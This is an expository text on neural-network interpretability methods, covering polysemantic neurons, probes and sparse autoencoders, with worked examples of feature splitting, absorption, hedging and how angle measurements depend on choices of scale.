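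Automatic measures of polysemanticity do not establish whether a neuron represents several concepts or one feature they share, because many of them rely on a predefined set of concepts. Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, multiply three scores: how clearly a neuron's top images form separate groups, how well the groups match labelled categories, and how much the groups differ in meaning. They found much higher values in the later layers of ResNet-50. But a neuron that detects V shapes in both cats and cars could also get a high value, because the cat and car images form separate groups and belong to different categories.

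### Did a shortage of neurons cause the mixing?

If Cammarata is right about InceptionV1, the mixing in its last layer had little to do with a shortage of neurons. When researchers first studied the network, almost none of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret. He says that 99% to 100% of them are after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data. The concepts in the data did not change, so competition among them for a fixed number of neurons cannot be the whole explanation. However, Cammarata also writes that architectural problems had made the later layers "overflow", which could mean that those layers had too little usable room even though the network as a whole was large enough.

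A more direct test would be to train the network without pictures of cars. If it had packed two unrelated concepts into one neuron, the neuron might become a pure cat detector or do something else. If the neuron detects V shapes, it should still respond to foxes and flames, and probably to the fronts of cars, even though the network was never trained on them.

The evidence from language models is less direct. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata and his colleagues counted each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". They estimated that about 90% of poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata also judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model, have one main meaning. In 2023, he had been able to interpret only 1.7% of that model's neurons. The sampling error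 on the 70% is only about 4 percentage points, so the main uncertainty is what counts as one meaning. Thezvi warns that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable.

Counting poles separately also makes the result look tidier. If a neuron responds to French when positive and to sarcasm when negative, each pole has a single concept, but the neuron still serves two. A pole with "one main job" may also have minor related ones, and possibly weak activations with other causes. Much of the interference between overlapping concepts would appear in those weak activations.

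Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the definition is too loose. *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (IBTimes UK) reports that several of Cammarata's examples still look polysemantic to Nanda. He also doubts that understanding part of what a neuron does guarantees a complete picture. For example, a neuron for pointed objects could have a quite different effect when another neuron is also active.

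Even neurons with clear meanings may each explain very little of what a model does. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), the companion paper to Cammarata's essay, reports an experiment on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. For each token, the researchers kept only the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts and set the others to zero. The loss rose by only 2.9%.

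inneratom-ai then measured how many neurons 23 open models need to stay within the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold. This fits Cammarata's observation that larger models have narrower neurons. If each neuron covers less, its meaning is easier to state, but the model needs more of them for each token.

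### Splitting one neuron by its causes

Looking at what activates a neuron can also help to show whether it serves several concepts. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) starts with the image regions that activate a neuron most. For each region, it multiplies the activation of every neuron in the previous layer by the weight connecting that neuron to the studied one. This gives a list of contributions for each region. Similar lists are grouped together, and each group becomes a subunit. A weight that matters mainly to one group is assigned to that group's subunit, and the subunits share the remaining weights.

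Suppose a neuron has four inputs, each with a weight of 1. Pictures of dogs activate the inputs at 0.8, 0.7, 0 and 0.2, and pictures of violins activate them at 0, 0, 0.9 and 0.2. The dog subunit gets the first two weights, the violin subunit gets the third, and they split the fourth equally. For a picture of a dog, the subunits give 1.6 and 0.1, which add up to the 1.7 the neuron gave before the split. The sum always matches the original value, so the split doesn't change the network's output.

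If this method were applied to the cat-and-car neuron, similar contributions from the same contour detectors would support Cammarata's interpretation. Different contributions would count against it, but not decisively, because "Do it yourself" must also reach its neuron partly by a different route from "iy", even if the network learned one as an extension of the other. The next layer receives only the sum of the contributions. A value of 1.7 could come from a dog or from something else that activates the neuron equally strongly, so the next layer has to use other neurons as well to distinguish them.

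### What a claim about one neuron needs

Researchers first have to look at a neuron's full range of activations to support the claim that it represents dogs. In the earlier example, the neuron might have activations above 0.8 for dogs and between 0.2 and 0.4 for everything else. The 90 images that activate it most would then all show dogs, although more than two thirds of the images that activate it do not. *NeuronScope* (2026) describes a method that splits a neuron's description into separate conditions and groups the related ones. The method starts from the text that activates the neuron most, so it could miss weaker responses with other causes.

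A neuron's weaker responses may also carry information. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* reports that even neurons strongly associated with one concept responded to others, but that different concepts tended to produce activations in different ranges, with little overlap. An activation of 0.3 could then indicate a different concept than an activation of 0.8. This helps identify concepts only if the ranges stay separate when several concepts occur together, because their contributions can add up to a value in another concept's range.

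The neuron's description also needs testing on inputs unlike those that suggested it. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* describes a sparse autoencoder latent for the letter b that also responded to strings such as "getBean" and "listBox". A description of this latent scored 0.93 on new tokens from the original task but only 0.55 on the model's whole vocabulary.

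Removal tests also need comparisons. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* removed groups of 142 neurons from GPT-2 and measured the effect on texts containing 53 ambiguous words. The table shows the change in perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text.

| Neurons removed | Change for texts with sense A | Change for texts with sense B |
|---|---|---|
| Selective for sense A | +0.55 | −0.10 |
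| Selective for sense B | +0.10 | +2.62 |
| Indifferent to sense | −0.07 | +0.17 |
| Random | −0.64 | −0.32 |

Removing the neurons for sense B clearly damaged predictions for that sense and hardly affected those for sense A. The result for sense A is less convincing. Removing random neurons (last row) changed perplexity by a similar amount, though in the opposite direction, so an effect of that size is not proof that the neurons matter.

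Finally, researchers have to search for other neurons that carry the concept. In the same study, a probe could identify a word's sense with 91.1% accuracy from the selective neurons, but it also reached 68.9% with random neurons. Some information about sense was therefore available outside the neurons that seemed to represent it. Removing neurons together can show whether the model uses that information, which a probe cannot. If removing either of two neurons alone reduces the number of correct answers by 1% and removing both reduces it by 30%, each can largely compensate for the loss of the other, and a test of one neuron would have missed most of the effect.

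## Does reading directions instead of neurons avoid the problem?

A concept can involve a hundred neurons and still have a single direction, so researchers who read directions don't need the network to give each concept its own neuron. But the direction they find depends on their method as well as the network. A probe's direction changes with the examples the researcher compares, and a direction from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) changes with the number of directions the SAE is set to learn.

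### Probes depend on the contrast set

To fit a probe, a researcher runs inputs with and without the concept through the network and records a layer's activations. The researcher then finds the flat boundary that best separates the two sets of activations. The concept's direction is at right angles to this boundary. Freiesleben describes a method by Kim and colleagues (2018) that adds or subtracts some of this direction and checks whether the network's predictions change. Kim and colleagues found, for example, that one image classifier relied on gender to recognise aprons, which it associated with women.

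In this method, the examples alone define the concept. Freiesleben, following Räz (2023), notes that one set of examples can share several concepts. If basketballs are the only orange objects in the dataset, the direction found for "basketball" may be the direction for "orange".

An even simpler probe subtracts the average activations of the contrast set from those of the concept's examples, so the direction it finds depends on the contrast set. Suppose a layer has two neurons. The first has an activation of 1 for anything orange, and the second has an activation of 1 for the seams of a basketball. Every basketball then gives (1, 1).

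| Objects in the contrast set | Their average activations | Probe's direction | Angle from the "seams" axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey stones | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 45° |
| Half grey stones, half pumpkins | (0.5, 0) | (0.5, 1) | 27° |
| Pumpkins | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0° |

The network and the basketballs are the same in every row.

Even with a good contrast set, the best direction for reading a concept can depend on other concepts. Suppose one concept has the direction (1, 0) and another has (0.6, 0.8). Reading the first along (1, −0.75) instead of (1, 0) removes the interference from the second, so a probe fitted to examples of both would tilt that way. If the second concept never occurred in the examples, the probe would stay at (1, 0) and give false readings when that concept appeared.

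### The list is a second budget

Probes can find only concepts for which someone has collected examples. An SAE needs no labels. It has an encoder, which turns a layer's activations a into one number for each latent, and a decoder, which multiplies each latent's direction by its number and adds up the results:

f = ReLU(W_enc(a − b_dec) + b_enc)

â = W_dec f + b_dec

W_enc and W_dec are weights, b_enc and b_dec are constants, and â is the reconstruction. In the basic version, training minimises

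‖a − â‖² + λ Σ_i f_i

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises activity, so that only a few latents are active on each input, and λ sets its strength. Barez and colleagues explain that the directions usually have a fixed length, because otherwise the SAE could halve every f and double every direction, which would reduce the penalty without making the SAE any sparser.

The researcher thus sets two limits, one on how many latents the list contains and the other, through λ, on how many are active at once. Neither limit is part of the network under study, so if changing one of them changes a latent, that change is not evidence of how the network stores the concept.

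When the list of latents is longer, general latents tend to split into specific ones. For example, a latent for mathematics might split into one for algebra and another for geometry. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) credit Bricken and colleagues (2023) with first describing this. Chanin's team looked for latents that represent a word's first letter in Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model from Google. An SAE with about 16,000 latents had two for the letter L, one for the capital and one for the lower case.

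To detect such splits, they fitted probes to the best latent for a letter, then to the best two, and so on. They scored each probe with F1, which is 1 only if the probe picks out every instance and nothing else. Going from one latent to two clearly raised the score for L but hardly changed the score for N.

Splitting does little harm if the researcher finds all the parts. It can help, as when a latent for "bank" splits into "investment bank" and "river bank". But Barez and colleagues note that splitting can also leave latents that respond to the word "bank" in any context.

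### Absorption

A general latent can also develop gaps. Chanin and colleagues found a latent that seemed to represent "starts with S", with an F1 of 0.81. It was active for most words that start with S, but for "short", a latent for that specific word was active instead. The "short" latent's direction was only about a fifth as similar to the direction of a "starts with S" probe as the main latent's was, but the "short" latent was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of the probe's direction.

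They then tested whether the model used this contribution. Switching off the "short" latent affected the model's ability to name the word's first letter far more than switching off any other latent. When they first removed the part of the latent along the probe's direction, switching it off had no significant effect. The model still had the information about S, but this SAE had combined it with the direction for "short".

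Chanin and colleagues call this absorption. Training favours it because a latent that mixes two features can reduce the penalty on activity. Suppose "starts with S" has the direction (1, 0) and "short" has the direction (0, 1), so the word "short" gives (1, 1). Two separate latents reconstruct this exactly with an activation of 1 each, for a total of 2. A single latent with the direction (0.71, 0.71) also reconstructs it exactly, with an activation of 1.41.

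In a toy experiment, an SAE had four latents for four concepts whose directions were at right angles to each other. When the concepts were independent, the SAE recovered all four. When a specific concept could occur only with a more general one, the general concept's latent switched off whenever the specific concept was present, and the specific concept's latent direction became a mixture of both. The latents for the two unrelated concepts stayed correct, so the dependence was limited to the related pair.

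Absorption occurred in every language-model SAE tested, including hundreds of open ones. It was more common in SAEs with more latents and in those with fewer latents active at once. The count included only clear cases, in which the main latents were completely inactive and one other latent had a much larger effect than the rest, so the true rate is probably higher.

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* disputes part of this explanation. In one SAE with about 4,000 latents, the latent for S failed to activate on 682 tokens that start with S. On 306 of these, a latent for the fragment "st" was active instead, but it also activated on "estanding", which does not start with S. Almost none of the absorbing latents were just more specific versions of the general latent, and about half of the tokens that activated them did not start with the letter in question.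 Absorption can therefore also occur between overlapping concepts that people have no words for, such as "S near the start".

### Merging in two dimensions

*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) describes a different problem with short lists. When an SAE has no room for a concept, it can mix part of that concept into the latent for a related one. The simplest way to see why is to look for the best single direction for two concepts.

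Suppose concept 1 is present in half of all inputs, and concept 2 is present in half of those inputs and no others. Each concept, when present, adds 1 along its own axis. Half of the data points are at (0, 0), a quarter at (1, 0) and a quarter at (1, 1). Principal component analysis finds the line through the centre of the data with the smallest average squared distance from the points.

The variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 along the first axis and 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875 along the second. The covariance, which measures how far the concepts occur together more often than by chance, is 0.25 − 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. The angle θ between the best line and the first axis follows from

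tan 2θ = 2 × 0.125 / (0.25 − 0.1875) = 4

This gives an angle of about 38 degrees. If the concepts occur equally often but independently, the covariance is 0 and so is the angle.

| When concept 2 occurs (a quarter of inputs in every row) | Angle of the best line from concept 1 | Variance lost |
|---|---|---|
| Independently of concept 1 | 0° | 43% |
| Only with concept 1 | 38° towards concept 2 | 21% |
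| Only without concept 1 | 38° away from concept 2 | 21% |

A pure direction for concept 1 would lose 43% of the variance in all three cases. When the concepts are related, the mixed direction halves that loss but doesn't represent either concept by itself.

Principal component analysis illustrates the mechanism, but unlike an SAE, it has no ReLU or penalty on activity, and any further lines it finds are at right angles to the first. However, Chanin and colleagues found the same effect when they trained SAEs with one latent. In one experiment, concept 1 was present on 25% of inputs and concept 2 on a fifth of those. The latent's component along concept 2 was about a quarter as large as its component along concept 1. The formula above gives an angle of 14 degrees at these rates, which corresponds to the same ratio.

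When the concepts were independent, the latent represented concept 1 correctly. When concept 2 was more common in the absence of concept 1, the latent contained a negative amount of concept 2, as in the last row of the table. If concept 2 was only somewhat more common with concept 1, a stronger penalty could prevent merging, because a mixed latent is then active more often. A stronger penalty did not help if concept 2 occurred only with concept 1, because mixing it in never activates the latent on additional inputs. With two latents, the SAE recovered both concepts if they were merely correlated, but absorption occurred if one required the other.

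### What happens when the list gets longer

Chanin and colleagues measured merging in language models with a comparison much like the one Ramsey and colleagues lacked. They added 64 latents to a trained SAE and trained it on another 250 million tokens. As a control, they trained the original SAE on the same tokens without the extra latents. If an old latent's direction had included part of a concept that now had its own latent, the old direction should have lost that part.

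They measured how far the old latents differed between the two SAEs along the new directions, then subtracted the difference expected along 64 random directions. The result was above zero for every list length tested, from 128 to 65,536 latents, and was much larger for lists of up to about 4,000.

In a separate test, they added a single latent to an SAE with 8,192. The new latent responded to style sheet links in web page code. The old latent that lost most of this direction had responded to "rel", an attribute that web pages use mainly for such links. Adding the new latent changed the most closely related old latent most, as the two-dimensional example predicts.

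Lengthening the list reduces merging but makes splitting and absorption more common. There may also be no length at which the latents match the network's own basic units. *A is for Absorption* cites evidence for this from Bussmann, Leask and others, who in 2024 trained a second SAE on the directions of the first. The second SAE broke a latent for Einstein into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

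*The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay written in a personal capacity by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, points out that there is no useful upper limit on the length of a list of latents either. A list with one latent for every data point would reconstruct the data points perfectly without explaining them.

The essay also imagines a network that represents three colours and three shapes separately. Six latents would be enough to describe it, but a longer list might have nine, one for each coloured shape. The penalty on activity would favour the nine latents for the same reason it favours absorption. A researcher who found them could wrongly conclude that the network stores each combination as a separate concept.

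### How many latents are active at once

Experiments in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* varied both limits. One experiment used data made up of overlapping clusters, each representing a concept. For each cluster, the researchers found all the latents that were active for every training example in it, then checked which inputs activated all of those latents.

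With about two latents active at once, 59% of concepts in ReLU SAEs and 76% in Top-K SAEs, which keep only the highest-scoring latents, were indistinguishable from another concept by this test. With about 64 active, roughly three quarters of concepts had a combination of latents that did not fully cover any other concept. The same concepts were easier to tell apart when the SAE could use more latents at a time.

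The researchers also trained SAEs on a vision model's activations for ten kinds of object and on a text model's activations for sentences from Yelp reviews. When more latents were active at once, identifying a concept as well as possible generally took more latents in combination. Among ReLU SAEs with about the same number of active latents, those with longer lists of latents tended to need fewer per concept. In one case, the best single latent identified tench, a kind of fish, with an F1 of 0.446, while five together reached 0.768. But 12 of the 15 concepts in these two datasets were identified best overall by a single Top-K latent, so the number of latents a concept needs also depends on the type of SAE.

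When the researchers left tench out of an SAE's training data, combinations of latents for other things could still partly identify it. The vision model had not changed, so this tests how the SAE's latents depend on the SAE's training data, not how the network depends on its own.

One study tested whether relations between concepts carried over to latents in 36 sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B. Every word that starts with "st" also starts with "s", so the "st" latent should be active for a subset of the words that activate the "s" latent. Of 58,104 such pairs, only 0.8% kept this relation, and in 39% both concepts had the same latent. "Tw" tended to end up under "w" instead of "t". The relations between latents therefore don't reliably show how the concepts relate.

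### Different random starts

Two SAEs trained on the same data with the same settings can also differ. Barez and colleagues cite Paulo and Belrose, who found that changing only the random starting weights can produce substantially different lists of latents. Frequent latents with a clear meaning tend to recur, while rare ones vary. Barez and colleagues also say that often fewer than half the latents are the same across runs, but they don't cite a study for that figure.

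The network is identical in all these runs, so the variation comes from training the SAE. One reason is that more than one combination of concepts may produce the same activations. In the two-neuron layer described earlier, the activations (0.6, 0.8) could come from the third concept alone or from the first two together. If the list has all three directions, the penalty is lower for the third alone, because its activation is 1 and the other two add up to 1.4. The SAE would attribute the activations to the third concept even if the input contained the first two.

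### Remedies

Nested SAEs, also called matryoshka SAEs, are designed to reduce absorption. In one example from *Feature Hedging*, the first 128 latents have to reconstruct the activations by themselves, as do the first 512, 2,048 and 8,192, and the full set of 32,768. The smaller sets learn general concepts, and a gap in a general latent increases their reconstruction error. But because these sets have few latents, they merge related concepts.

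Chanin and colleagues tried to make these two errors cancel, since merging adds some of the specific concept to the general latent's encoder and absorption subtracts some. In a toy model with one general and three specific concepts, weighting the inner list a quarter as heavily as the full one worked almost perfectly. For Gemma 2 2B, they reduced the weight by about a quarter at each step inwards. This did better on three measures than either an ordinary SAE or a nested one with equal weights. They could not explain why one measure favoured heavier inner lists. They also showed that a single weight cannot always correct every concept.

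Another remedy is to test latents by intervention. Barez and colleagues suggest asking whether switching off the latent removes the concept from the model's responses, whether activating only this latent produces the behaviour that goes with the concept, and whether its effect matches the concept and nothing else. These tests can expose a merged latent, but they can miss absorption if the researcher picks the wrong inputs. For example, switching off the "starts with S" latent cannot affect "short", because that latent is not active for the word.

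Researchers can also train several SAEs and keep only the latents that recur across runs. This removes latents that are due to chance, but merging and absorption are likely to recur too, because they reduce the error that training minimises. To find out whether a latent depends on the budget, researchers also have to vary the total number of latents and the number active at once.

Barez and colleagues describe a more drastic approach, which trains the language model further together with its SAE and forces the SAE's directions to be at right angles to each other. Each activation pattern then has only one decomposition, so the latents are easier to recover. But this changes the model, so the results may not apply to the original.

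When researchers already know which concept they want, a probe may work better than any of these. In *A is for Absorption*, no SAE latents matched the probes at identifying first letters. The probe's direction depends on its contrast set, but researchers can at least inspect and change that set.

### Angles depend on how one measures length

Probes and SAEs both give directions, and researchers often compare them by their angles. In *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, Cain (2026) argues that these angles are partly a matter of convention. Suppose the next step in a network multiplies the activations h by weights W. If D is any matrix that has an inverse, we can replace h with Dh and W with WD⁻¹. The output is the same, because

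(WD⁻¹)(Dh) = Wh

But the angles between directions can change, as in the earlier example of two networks that represent the same concepts with different overlaps.

Cain tested this on two small image classifiers, one for handwritten digits and one for CIFAR-10. After the change, every prediction stayed the same, but the cosines between pairs of activation patterns shifted by an average of 0.13 for the digits and 0.05 for CIFAR-10. The images' ten nearest neighbours also changed noticeably in both networks. The size of these effects depends on the choice of D, so the test shows that angles can change but doesn't measure how unreliable they are in a typical network.

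The choice also affects which directions a method finds, because the reconstruction error is a squared length. If we double the second axis in the example with the 38-degree line, find the best line again and then undo the doubling, the line is 50 degrees from concept 1. The merged direction now contains more of concept 2 than of concept 1, although the concepts and their frequencies have not changed. One possible standard is to scale the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, but then every line has the same reconstruction error, so principal component analysis has no best line.

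A layer that represents more concepts than it has dimensions is in superposition on any scale, and false readings stay the same if the reading directions change along with the weights. Researchers cannot choose D freely if a ReLU comes between h and W. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, the same weights compress and reconstruct the concepts, so changing the angles in a pentagon would change the output.

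Claims about capacity shares in a large model are more vulnerable to the choice of how to measure length, because they rely on squared overlaps between directions. A researcher who says that a concept has half a dimension to itself should also say how they measured length, or show that the result holds for several reasonable measures.

### Are directions the right units?

All these methods assume that features are represented as directions. *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* distinguishes a weak version of this assumption from a strong one. The weak version is that networks represent some or many features as directions, and the strong version is that they represent all or nearly all features this way. According to the essay, the weak version is well supported. Finding many such directions does not establish the strong version, because SAEs can only find features that are represented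 as directions.

Even a direction that the network uses may have no meaning that people can recognise from the inputs. A computer program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, but the counter does not correspond to anything in the program's input or output. If a network has a similar internal variable, its latent would look meaningless to a researcher who studied only the texts that activate it. The essay also argues that a latent's meaning can vary with its role. In small language models, some latents seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural in one type of sentence, but their strongest activations across the whole dataset suggested something more specific.

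A network might also have knowledge that it does not represent anywhere. The essay takes this idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who called such knowledge tacit. A chess player needs some representation of the board, but not necessarily a stored rule for how knights move, because many separate habits could together produce only legal knight moves. The essay does not show that language models work this way, and its author regards SAEs as useful even if the strong version is false. But if a model does have tacit knowledge, researchers will not find it by listing more directions, and would have to study the computation that produces the behaviour.
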